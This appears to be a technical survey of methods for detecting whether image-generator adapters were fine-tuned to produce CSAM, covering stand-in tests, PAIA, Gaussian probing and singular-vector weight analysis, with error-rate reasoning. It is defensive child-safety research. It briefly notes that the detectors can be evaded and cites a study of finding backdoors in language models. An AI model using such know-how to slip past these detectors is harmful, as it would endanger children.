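Testers might want something closer to the real content, such as pornography in which adults pretend to be children, but this is now likely to be illegal in England and Wales too. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes an offence, which took effect on 6 November 2026, of possessing realistic pornography in which someone appears to be, or to be pretending to be, under 16. A tester could try the defence of legitimate reason. The minister may create testing defences only for listed offences, and would first have to add this one to the list.

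### Testing the two halves separately

Testers could also check separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can draw children. These checks use the real concepts, so the first premise holds and detection is easier. If the model can't produce one of the two under any prompt the testers try, it is unlikely to produce the combination. GLIDE, which couldn't draw people, is an extreme example.

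If a model can produce both sexual content and images of children, testing for each separately doesn't show how often it would combine them. Suppose that, for one set of prompts, 30% of the images contain sexual content and 20% show a child. The share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It would be 6% if the two were independent, but there is no reason to assume they are. The 20% limit also holds only if testers measure both shares on the same images, and running such prompts is likely to be the illegal test they were trying to avoid. If they use separate prompts for each, the two percentages put no limit on how often the model would combine them.

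Separate tests are therefore a reasonable way to decide which models need more scrutiny. Most general image generators can draw children, so the result will depend mostly on whether the model can produce adult content.

### Comparing models and allowing for error

A stand-in can't give the rate at which a model produces CSAM. Let $S$ be the rate for the stand-in and $R$ the rate for the real content, with

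$$R = kS$$

People barred from generating CSAM can't measure $k$, but they can compare two models without it if $k$ is the same for both. In the glasses experiment on CC3M, about 80% of queries succeeded without filtering and about 23% with it. The real rates are 40% and 11.5% if $k$ is 0.5, or 0.8% and 0.23% if $k$ is 0.01. In both cases, filtering lowers the rate by about 71%.

The stand-in should therefore keep whichever half of the real concept the developer has changed. A child wearing glasses is a sensible stand-in for judging a filter that removes children, because it still includes a child. It would show no improvement from a filter that removes adult content, because that filter lowers $k$ and leaves $S$ unchanged.

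A stand-in can also support a conclusion when the margin is very large. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could set a minimum time $t_{\max}$ that an attack should take, for example 20 years, and require

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time needed to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time to generate and check one picture, and $Q$ is the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success. With no adaptation and five seconds per picture, a target of 20 years would require about 126 million queries. The filtered CC3M model needed 12, so the filter would meet the target only if the real content were about ten million times harder to generate than a child wearing glasses. If it were a thousand times harder, the attempts would still take less than 17 hours.

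No such calculation can prove that a model is safe. Testers can't try every input, and Creţu and colleagues note that the theory of these models isn't mature enough for a formal proof. A low stand-in rate is even weaker evidence if the developer knew the stand-in in advance. If regulators always used children wearing glasses as the stand-in, a developer could erase that one combination from the model and pass the test. Regulators would do better to use several stand-ins and choose them after the developer has submitted the model.

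Authorised testers could find out which stand-ins are reliable by measuring both $R$ and $S$ on, say, ten models. They could publish only how well the two agree. With 25 illegal images per model, each real rate would be accurate to about 20%. The testers would have to create 250 illegal images, which is a serious drawback, but developers and researchers who are not allowed to create any could then use the results to choose their stand-ins.

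## Probing a fine-tuned model's internal responses

A tester can also run a diffusion model without finishing a picture, and record the numbers that each layer of its network computes as the model removes noise. Those numbers depend on what the model has learned, and two research groups have used them to work out what a model was fine-tuned on.

### Comparing a model with its base

Yuan and colleagues designed Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA) to check whether a fine-tuned model has learned a particular subject, such as one celebrity or one cartoon character. It resembles membership inference, except that the auditor's pictures only have to show the same subject as the training data. The auditor adds noise to a few pictures of the subject, then measures the denoising loss of the fine-tuned model, with weights $W'$, and of its base model, with weights $W$. The average difference is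 the calibrated error:

$$C_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{W'}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_{W}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $p$ is the encoded text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the auditor's pictures.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the base model's loss is 0.100 both on photographs of an actor and on photographs of other people. The fine-tuned model's loss is 0.085 on the actor and 0.102 on the others, so the calibrated error, which is the fine-tuned model's loss minus the base model's, is −0.015 for the actor and 0.002 for the others. Somebody probably fine-tuned the model on photographs of the actor. Subtracting the base model's loss also corrects for pictures that are easy for any model.

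The auditor usually doesn't know which words trigger the subject. Yuan and colleagues found that most of the roughly 100,000 adapters they examined on Civitai listed no trigger words. Unfortunately, the text matters most early in sampling, when the calibrated error is also most informative, because the early steps determine what the picture shows and the later ones add texture. For the early half of sampling, PAIA therefore uses the base model's cross-attention layers, which connect the picture to the prompt, and applies the adapter's changes everywhere else. For the later half, it applies all of the adapter's changes. An ordinary captioning program supplies the text.

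To decide how low the error has to be, PAIA measures the errors on a hundred or more pictures of unrelated subjects and flags the target subject if its errors are outliers by comparison.

Yuan and colleagues tested PAIA on adapters they had trained themselves, using 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters. They report 320 adapters, but the groups they list add up to 240. When each adapter had learned one subject, PAIA was right 92% of the time for both celebrities and cartoon characters. The best methods that generated pictures and classified them were right 75% of the time for celebrities and 79% for cartoon characters. PAIA detected 94% of the celebrities and all the cartoon characters that the adapters had learned. If half the tests used subjects the adapters hadn't learned, PAIA must have wrongly flagged about 10% of the unlearned celebrities and 16% of the unlearned cartoon characters.

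In tests on 690 models that users had shared on Civitai, accuracy ranged from 92.7% for films to 96.9% for cartoons. Many of the mistakes involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film. An auditor looking for abuse imagery would face a similar difficulty, because the related subject could be ordinary pictures of children.

### Why most auditors can't use PAIA for CSAM

PAIA requires pictures of the subject at every audit, and the tests on Civitai models used ten per model. Pictures of a cartoon character are easy to find, but a platform checking for CSAM would need ten abuse images, which it can't lawfully hold, and hashes can't replace them.

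A hotline that holds the images could run PAIA, which would suit a narrow question, such as whether an offender built an adapter to depict one known victim, but would be slow for a general search. Once Yuan and colleagues had set up the comparison for a model, they needed about 54 seconds for each further subject. At that speed, checking one adapter against 1,000 victims would take about 15 hours.

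### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, describe a method that doesn't need pictures of the subject. Their group included researchers from Thorn, and they call the method Gaussian probing, after the bell-curve distribution of the random noise it uses. It works like this:

1. The program loads the adapter together with its base model and draws several sets of pure noise, the same kind of noise from which the model would start a picture. Each set is a probe.
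2. It runs the denoising steps on each probe without a prompt. At every step, it records the activations of one or more chosen layers, meaning the numbers those layers pass on to the rest of the network.
3. It averages the activations over all the steps and probes, which gives one list of numbers for the adapter.
4. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose content is already known, uses the list to decide what kind of adapter it is.

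If $\Delta$ is the adapter's change to the weights, $\nu_j$ is the $j$th of $m$ probes and $H^{(t)}$ stands for the activations at step $t$ of $T$, the list is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

The classifier is linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (0.2, 0.7) for harmless adapters and (0.5, 0.4) for harmful ones. With weights of 1 and −1, the totals would average −0.5 for the harmless adapters and 0.1 for the harmful ones, so a cutoff of −0.2 would separate them.

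Averaging is necessary because a single probe starts the model towards one particular picture, and the activations partly reflect that picture's random details. Averaging over 512 independent probes reduces this random part to about 1/23 of its size with one probe. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart averages from different sets of probes, but the classifiers failed, so the choice of noise doesn't seem to matter much.

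At 30 steps each, 512 probes require 15,360 runs of the network, about as much computing as generating several hundred pictures. This adds up when there are many models to test, and Civitai's users reportedly train hundreds of thousands of adapters in a month. Using fewer probes would reduce the computing needed, and in one experiment four were enough.

The program never decodes the result into an image. However, a probe that goes through all the denoising steps leaves a nearly clean latent in the computer's memory, which a decoder could turn into a picture. A platform would be wise to get legal advice before probing suspected CSAM adapters. Other researchers tune their probes to make a classifier more accurate, but Suriyakumar and colleagues kept theirs random because, with CSAM adapters, tuned probes might lead the model to generate abuse images, and a court could see the tuning as intent.

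### Why noise can reveal a subject

A model's internal responses to random noise can show what someone trained it on. The explanation starts with the U-Net, the type of network in Stable Diffusion, which shrinks a picture to a small grid and then expands it again. In a model described in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels (196,608 numbers) becomes an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell (32,768 in all). *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) describes the activations at this middle stage as condensed, rich in information and consistent from one denoising step to the next. If the same features keep the same meaning throughout sampling, it makes sense to average the activations over the steps.

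An adapter shifts these activations. When its changes to the weights are small, the shift is roughly proportional to them:

$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu) - H^{(t)}(0;\nu) \approx J_t\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$ is the adapter's weight changes written as one long list, and $J_t$ is a table of how strongly each activation responds to each weight. Weight changes that barely affect the model's computation also barely shift the activations, so probing emphasises the changes that do affect it. Because an adapter is low-rank, the shift is confined to relatively few directions, so a linear classifier may be enough. Only experiments can show whether harmful and harmless adapters shift the activations in different directions.

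Language models provide a close parallel. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of fine-tuned models with those of their base models on the first few words of unrelated web text. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". When they added this difference back into the model's activations and gave it an ordinary request, it wrote about cake baking. They suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learned to favour one subject all the time because every training example shared it.

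*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that some information bypasses the middle of a U-Net. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that no single layer was best on every measure, so they combined several. In their tests with pornography, they also read the text encoder, because some adapters change only that part. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, combining parts raised the share of pornographic adapters they found by 28 percentage points over the best single part.

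### Adapters trained on pornography

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tried the method on adult pornography, which they could use lawfully. They trained 1,000 adapters on pornography and 1,000 on ordinary pictures, after removing any image that Thorn's software flagged as possible CSAM. They used three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL, and FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion weights and uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. They varied the training settings at random so that the content couldn't be inferred from them.

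The comparison method was a classifier that reads a compressed version of the adapter's raw weights without running the model. Both methods were almost perfect in five-fold cross-validation, which trains a classifier on four fifths of the adapters, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every adapter has been tested. But this test is fairly easy, because adapters made from the same collection of pictures appear in both the training and test sets.

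They therefore ran a leave-dataset-out test, training the classifiers without any adapters from one pornographic and one ordinary collection, then testing them on the excluded adapters. The raw-weight classifier did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, while Gaussian probing did better on SDXL.

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that raw weights performed better because they reveal which collection an adapter was trained on, rather than whether that collection was pornographic. As evidence, they show that raw weights can also be used to distinguish adapters trained on two different harmless collections. Gaussian probing could hardly do this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, but could to some extent on SDXL.

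This argument is only partly convincing. The raw weights clearly contain information about the collection, but the leave-dataset-out test used collections that were new to the classifier, so recognising old ones can't have helped much. The raw weights probably contain real evidence of pornography too. Adapters that other people made provide a better reason to distrust the raw weights.

### When training habits give the answer away

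Suriyakumar and colleagues downloaded more than 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, about half of them pornographic. The two methods did equally well on these. But the people who made the pornographic adapters had different training habits. Their adapters had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and they typically trained with larger adjustments. Both habits tend to make the total change to the weights bigger. The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes:

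$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

A classifier that used only the size of the update in each layer did about as well as the one that used the compressed weights. To find out how much each method depended on size, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers on the original adapters and then tested them on versions in which every update had the same size. The table gives the AUROC:

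| Method | Original adapters | Size differences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The raw-weight classifier had been using the size of the weight updates as a shortcut. That works only while people who train on pornography make larger updates than everyone else, and they could switch to smaller ones at any time without changing what their adapters produce.

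*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) gives a more extreme example from language models. A classifier based on adapter weights had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on adapters made with one training method. On adapters made with another method, its AUROC was 0.00, which means it ranked every pair backwards. Testing it only on the first method would not have revealed this failure.

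Gaussian probing has also worked well for other researchers. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested it on 957 harmless adapters covering seven kinds of subject, from birds to land cover, and it had an AUROC of 0.986. It reached 0.967 on adapters that differed only in the apparent age of the people, and 0.860 on adapters trained on different groups of related animals. Update size alone reached 0.850 on the seven subjects, even though Africa and colleagues had randomised the training settings, so the size of an update can evidently depend on its subject as well as on the settings its maker chooses.

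### The test on CSAM adapters

The most important experiment used adapters that offenders had specialised for CSAM. Authorised bodies held these files, and Suriyakumar and colleagues never possessed them or any CSAM. They deliberately don't explain how they arranged access. The harmless and pornographic adapters used for comparison came from Civitai. The researchers used 512 probes for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but only four for FLUX, because the model is large and security rules limited their computing.

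Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter:

| Base model | CSAM adapters found | Lower bound on the true share | Harmless adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 85% | under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 of 34 | 92% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 96% | 4.21% |

Zewe (2026), in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reported for MIT's news office that the procedure identified these models with "100 percent accuracy". The 100% is the share of CSAM adapters that the method found, and it doesn't measure how often the method wrongly flags other files.

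The samples are also small. By the same calculation as for a clean output test, a perfect result on $n$ adapters is consistent with a true detection rate as low as $0.05^{1/n}$. This is 96% for 74 adapters and 85% for the 18 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the method could be missing one CSAM adapter in seven and still have scored perfectly by luck.

Even these bounds assume that the adapters are independent. They might not be, because one offender can make several adapters from the same pictures, and cross-validation may then train the classifier on some and test it on the others. If the 74 FLUX adapters were ten groups of near-identical files, the lower bound would be about 74%.

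The CSAM adapters and the comparison adapters also came from different places, so a classifier could detect differences in source instead of content. For example, offenders may prefer certain versions of a base model. Tests of membership inference had the same flaw when researchers took training images from LAION and other images from MS-COCO. Gaussian probing resists the size shortcut, but that is only one of the possible shortcuts. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe their results as evidence that the adapters are separable under current conditions, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

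Still, finding 126 out of 126 is impressive, and the raw-weight classifier did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. Gaussian probing also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of the pornographic adapters as CSAM. Some of those labels may be correct, because nobody knows exactly what Civitai's users trained their adapters on.

### How many flags would be correct

Zewe suggests that a hosting platform could use the method to remove unsafe models quickly or block them at upload. Whether that is sensible depends mostly on the false positive rate, because nearly all uploads are harmless.

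Suppose that users upload 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. A classifier finds all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 99,900, which is 999 adapters. Only 100 of its 1,099 flags are correct, or about 9%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of uploads is harmful, the classifier finds a share $d$ of those, and its false positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

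| False positive rate | Flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 50% |
| 1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 4.21%, as for harmless adapters on FLUX | 4,306 | 2% |

If the classifier found only 85 of the 100 harmful adapters, the share of flags that were correct at a 1% false positive rate would fall only from 9% to 8%. Missing 15 adapters would be serious for the children concerned, but it would hardly change the reviewers' workload. The headline figure of 100% doesn't show the share of flags that are correct, which is the number that matters most to a platform deciding what to do with a flag.

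This experiment also could not have shown that the false positive rate is as low as 0.1%. Even if the method had produced no false positives on 1,000 harmless adapters, the true rate could still be 0.3%. Establishing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless adapters for each base model, with no false positives. Harmless adapters are lawful and easy to download, so somebody could run this test fairly soon.

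Image classifiers can do much better than 9%. OpenAI released a free CSAM image classifier in November 2026, and reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That figure depends on how many of the images fal checked were CSAM, so it doesn't prove that the image classifier has a lower false positive rate. The fal reviewers could also look at the flagged images, while someone reviewing a flagged adapter has only a file of numbers and in most cases can't lawfully generate an image to check.

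Automatic removal would therefore be a mistake at a 1% false positive rate, since it would remove about ten harmless uploads for every harmful one. The platform could more reasonably hold back a flagged file while staff check its description, its sample pictures and the account's other uploads, then refer the most suspicious cases to an authorised body.

A second automatic test would also help. If it confirmed 90% of the harmful adapters and only 1% of the false alarms, about 100 flags would remain, and 90 of them would be correct. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If harmless drawings of children caused false alarms in both, for instance, the second test would help little.

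### What counts as specialisation

Zewe's article quotes Suriyakumar as saying that platforms can now test whether a model is "capable of generating CSAM". The method is narrower than that, because Suriyakumar and colleagues define a positive case as an adapter that someone fine-tuned directly on CSAM. It tests for specialisation, so an adapter that it does not flag may still be able to produce abuse images.

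Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude general base models from the method's scope and leave open whether probing could ever assess them. They also exclude merged models and combinations of adapters. Users often load several adapters at once, and testing each one separately doesn't show what they do together. Yuan and colleagues didn't test such combinations either.

Within that scope, Gaussian probing has a large practical advantage over PAIA. Its classifier needs CSAM adapters only during training, which an authorised body can supervise. A platform could then use the classifier without holding any abuse images or CSAM adapters. But the three base models have different layers, so Suriyakumar and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each. When a new base model becomes popular, platforms will have no classifier for it until authorised bodies have collected enough CSAM adapters made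 for that model to train one.

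## Reading an adapter's subject directly from its weights

Gaussian probing runs each adapter together with its base model thousands of times. Analyzing only the numbers in the adapter's file would take much less computation, since it requires some linear algebra but no running of the model. This idea comes from a young field called weight space learning, in which researchers treat trained models as data. A classifier can learn from thousands of labelled models, much as an image classifier learns from thousands of labelled pictures. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes early work from around 2020 that tried to predict a network's performance from its weights. Researchers have since built large collections of models to learn from, including one of 161,000 Stable Diffusion adapters.

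### What uploaders disclose

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that model-sharing platforms still rely heavily on the descriptions, tags, trigger words and sample pictures that uploaders provide. An uploader can omit or falsify any of these.

Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 image adapters on one large platform to see how much they could learn from the adapters' descriptions and files. They could nearly always identify the base model, and usually the rank. What else they could learn depended mostly on the uploader's training program. About 21% of the adapters came from a program that writes a detailed record into the file, including how often each trigger word appeared in the captions. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, a step count and one trigger word.

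Of the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, only 22 showed the full pattern that the researchers associate with a deliberately hidden subject. This is only partly reassuring, because the uploader also controls the record.

### Finding the direction an adapter adds

Africa and colleagues therefore ignore the description and read the weights:

1. For each of the chosen layers, the program combines the adapter's two small tables into the full update, $\Delta W = BA$.
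2. It finds the update's leading left singular vector, $u_1$, which is the direction in which the update pushes that layer's output most strongly.
3. It joins the vectors from all the layers into one long list. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 it uses 16 cross-attention layers, which give 12,480 numbers.
4. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose subjects are known, uses the list to decide what the adapter's subject is.

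The second step relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any table of numbers as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_k$, and shifts the output along one direction, $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ scales this shift and is largest for the first piece.

Suppose that an update has only two rows, (3, 0) and (4, 0). It turns the input (1, 0) into the output (3, 4) and ignores the second input number completely. The output (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the leading direction:

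$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix} = 5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Doubling every weight changes the rows to (6, 0) and (8, 0) and the output to (6, 8), which has length 10. The leading direction is still (0.6, 0.8).

The program has to combine $B$ and $A$ first because many different pairs give the same update. In the example, $B$ could be the column (3, 4) and $A$ the row (1, 0), or $B$ could be (6, 8) and $A$ (0.5, 0). In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from Stable Diffusion adapters which facial features the training pictures had in common. Three networks that read $B$ and $A$ separately had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61, while a method that first removed the ambiguity between equivalent pairs reached 0.90.

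### Why a direction can reveal the subject

Africa and colleagues explain their choice with a simplified adapter that does two things. It recognises when its subject is wanted, and it pushes the picture towards that subject. If $a$ is the cue it responds to, $w$ the direction of the push and $\gamma$ its strength, then

$$\Delta W = \gamma\,w a^\top$$

For an input $x$, the adapter changes the output by $w$ times a single number, $\gamma\,a^\top x$. The change therefore always lies along $w$, the direction that $u_1$ recovers. Scaling the update changes only $\gamma$, and using a different cue changes only $a$. For example, an update with rows (0, 3) and (0, 4) responds to the second input number instead of the first, but its leading direction is the same.

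Real updates contain several pieces, so this is a reason to try the method and not a proof that it works. To check, Africa and colleagues trained 957 harmless adapters in seven categories and gave the classifier different features of the same updates:

| What the classifier reads in each layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Three leading left singular vectors | 0.985 |
| Leading left singular vector | 0.979 |
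| Eight largest singular values | 0.959 |
| Total size of the update | 0.850 |
| Leading right singular vector | 0.822 |

The direction of the push identifies the subject best, and adding the second and third directions helps little. The right singular vector, which describes the cue, does worst. The singular values, which give strength but no direction, do surprisingly well, so strength has some relation to the subject.

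An adapter's strength also depends on how it was trained, which led the raw-weight classifier on Civitai's pornographic adapters to rely on a shortcut. The leading direction, $u_1$, seems to avoid this problem. Africa and colleagues could predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser from $u_1$ only about as well as by guessing.

### Tests on harmless adapters

The seven categories were faces grouped by apparent age, groups of related species, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. Africa and colleagues measured how well the classifier separated each category from the other six, and the average AUROC in their main test was 0.976. When the classifier had to pick a single category, it was right about 76% of the time, averaged over the categories. It mostly confused birds, scenes, textures and the groups of related species with one another.

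Each category's pictures also came from their own collection, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the subject. Two of the collections included birds, which allowed a test of this. A bird detector trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.957. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, its AUROC fell to 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which was used for training. Africa and colleagues conclude that $u_1$ captures the subject and not merely the collection. That seems right, but the drop suggests that the collection contributed too.

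Apparent age is the category that matters most for child safety. On 300 adapters trained on faces of children, youths or adults, the method had an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one collection of AI-generated portraits, so differences between collections can't explain this result. But the test also doesn't show how well the method would detect adapters trained on pictures of children from other sources.

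### Combining directions with Gaussian probing

Here are the AUROCs beside those from Africa and colleagues' tests of Gaussian probing, which used 1,024 probes per adapter:

| Test | AUROC, leading directions | AUROC, Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Groups of related species | 0.987 | 0.860 |

Probing did better on birds, scenes and textures, while the leading directions did better on age, objects, land cover and related species. Combining the two methods raised the AUROC for the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995. It also raised the share of adapters assigned to the right category, averaged over categories, to between 88% and 90%. On the same adapters, the directions alone reached 74% and probing alone reached 82%.

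The two methods therefore make partly different mistakes, so each is useful as a check on the other. Since the directions take so little computing, a platform could calculate them for every upload and probe only the suspicious adapters. Any adapter that the first test missed would then never be probed, so the first cutoff should be set to flag borderline cases too.

### Adapters that have nothing to do with age

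Most uploads have nothing to do with children, so a detector that confidently labelled every adapter "child" or "adult" would be useless. Africa and colleagues took a detector trained only on the three age groups and tested it on 627 adapters of birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The highest of the three probabilities averaged 0.367, close to the 0.333 that a completely undecided detector would give each group, and it never exceeded 0.7, the level the researchers counted as confident.

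There were no confident errors in 627 tries, so the true rate for adapters like these is probably below 0.5%. That is a good result, but at that rate a platform with 100,000 uploads could still have almost 500 such errors.

The detector also had low confidence on 100 adapters trained on faces without age labels, where its highest probability averaged 0.40. Africa and colleagues take this as a sign that it responds to age and not simply to faces. But the people in those pictures presumably had apparent ages, so the detector may have failed to recognise age in unfamiliar faces. Each adapter may also have been trained on people of different ages, in which case low confidence would be correct. A detector that is rarely confident will make few confident errors, so only tests on children's faces from other sources could show whether it is confident when it should be.

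Another experiment tested 270 adapters trained on mixtures of adults' and children's faces, from 10% to 90% children. The detector had not been trained on mixtures, but the probability it gave to "child" rose steadily with the share of children and passed one half at about 55%. This is good evidence that the score reflects the content of the training pictures. To catch adapters with a smaller share of children, a platform would need a lower cutoff and would have to accept more false alarms.

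Labelled examples turn out to be essential. Africa and colleagues tried novelty detection, which learns what most adapters look like and flags unusual ones, without using labelled examples of the target subject. It detected texture adapters with an AUROC of 0.96 and scene adapters with 0.92. For the age adapters, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance, evidently because an adapter trained on children's faces isn't unusual compared with the others.

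### Subjects hidden behind a trigger word

An adapter that shows its subject only with a secret trigger word should still have the subject's direction in its weights. Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters that showed an age group without a trigger word and 60 that showed it only with one. The method separated the three age groups perfectly in the adapters that needed no trigger. In the others, the average AUROC was 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths.

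The paper compares the AUROC of 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, which is the accuracy of guessing among three groups. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of the number of groups, so the margin over chance is 0.33, not 0.50. The result is still well above chance, particularly for children.

Africa and colleagues also altered the weights of finished adapters in several simple ways, and the detector's results hardly changed. They did find some moderately effective ways to evade it, but they have not published them.

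### From stand-ins to abuse material

All of these adapters were harmless. Apparent age is only half of what defines CSAM, so a working age detector would also flag an adapter trained on ordinary pictures of children to illustrate a picture book. A platform would need separate evidence of sexual content. It could train a second detector on adapters of adult pornography, but adapters trained on abuse images might not resemble a simple combination of adapters for children and adapters for pornography.

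Suriyakumar and colleagues think their raw-weight classifier struggled with real CSAM adapters because it had to process many numbers per adapter and had very few CSAM adapters to train on. Training on harmless stand-ins avoids the shortage, since researchers can make as many as they like. In Africa and colleagues' tests, three adapters per category gave an AUROC of about 0.87, and 80 gave about 0.97. But it is still unknown whether a detector trained on stand-ins would recognise real CSAM adapters. An authorised body that already holds such adapters could find out fairly quickly, because the calculation runs on an ordinary processor.

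Each adapter in the main benchmark was also trained on a single subject, whereas real adapters often mix several. The leading direction captures only the strongest change in each layer, so it may reveal little about a second subject.

Like Gaussian probing, the method needs a separate detector for each base model. Africa and colleagues repeated their tests on SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell and got AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.978 for age. These tests matter because only 4% of the adapters in their survey were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model they used in most of their experiments, while 69% were for some version of FLUX.

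In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024), Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues show why one detector can't serve every base model. They trained two groups of 500 small image classifiers, teaching each classifier 25 of 50 possible kinds of picture, and tried to tell from its weights which 25 it had learned. The answers were 84% correct for the group that shared the same starting weights, but only 50% correct, the same as guessing, for the group in which each classifier started from its own random weights. Adding models with other starting weights to the detector's training data made the results worse. Fortunately, among about 250,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, half belonged to just 20 families, each descended from a single model.

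Africa and colleagues read only layers of the denoising network and did not test changes to the text encoder. About half of the adapters with detailed training records had changed the text encoder. Most of these probably changed the denoising network too, but this method could not identify the subject of an adapter that changed only the text encoder.

An experiment with language models shows that reading weights directly can fail on adapters. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer received a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 fine-tuned models with a hidden behaviour and none of 80 clean ones, but it also flagged none of 48 adapters. One table in the summary was empty because it covered a type of layer that these adapters hadn't changed. When the same reviewer received a comparison of the models'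 outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48.

### What else adapter weights reveal

The size of an update is a good guide to the number of training pictures, though it is less useful for identifying their subject. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, found that Stable Diffusion adapters trained on fewer pictures had larger updates, probably because they overfit sooner. Their program compares the singular values in each layer with those of adapters whose training set sizes are known, then combines the layers' predictions by voting. For sets of one to six pictures, the estimate was off by 0.36 pictures on average. For sets of 1 to 50, the program chose among only six possible sizes. It was correct 86% of the time and off by 1.48 pictures on average. Accuracy can drop considerably when an adapter was trained differently from the reference adapters.

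An investigator could use an estimate of the size of an adapter's training set alongside membership inference. If the estimate is about 20 pictures and membership tests have flagged 15, there are probably a few left to find.

Other methods are designed to name the subject without a fixed list of categories. Horwitz and colleagues trained 10,000 Stable Diffusion adapters, each on five to ten pictures of one subject, such as a breed of dog. Their method, ProbeX, learns to match an adapter's weights with an embedding of the subject's name, so it can recognise subjects absent from its own training data. It picked the right name from 30 new ones 90% of the time. In a harder test, with 150 new names and fewer adapters per subject, it was right only half the time.

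*What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) raised that last figure to 98%. ProbeX multiplies a layer's update by a set of learned test inputs and examines the results, but different updates can give the same result. For example, an update with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) and one with rows (3, 1) and (4, 2) both turn the input (1, 0) into (3, 4). Heo and colleagues also test the update from the output side and measure how similar its rows and columns are to one another, which distinguishes many such pairs.

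These figures come from adapters that each have one clearly defined subject. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts* warns that in real uploads, fine-tuning often changes related content as well as the intended subject, so finding what changed doesn't establish what someone trained the adapter to produce.

A small study of language models supports the emphasis on directions. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) made 36 adapters from 18 datasets in five domains, such as medicine and computer code, and described each adapter only by the sizes of its updates. A classifier using these descriptions always identified which known dataset an adapter was trained on. For adapters trained on a new dataset, it gave the right domain only 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and with so few datasets the difference could be luck. Rane thinks the most likely reason for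 the low score is that the descriptions left out the singular directions. The perfect score on known datasets is also a warning that a classifier can recognise every dataset it was trained on while detecting very little of what they have in common.

### Full models

Some of these methods also work on fully fine-tuned models, which have no adapter. Heo and colleagues tested image classifiers fine-tuned on 50 out of 100 kinds of picture. Their method correctly judged whether a given kind was among those 50 in 78% to 92% of cases, depending on the base model, compared with 50% for guessing. For an image generator, a platform could subtract the base model's weights from the uploaded model's and compute the leading directions of the difference, although Africa and colleagues tested only adapters.

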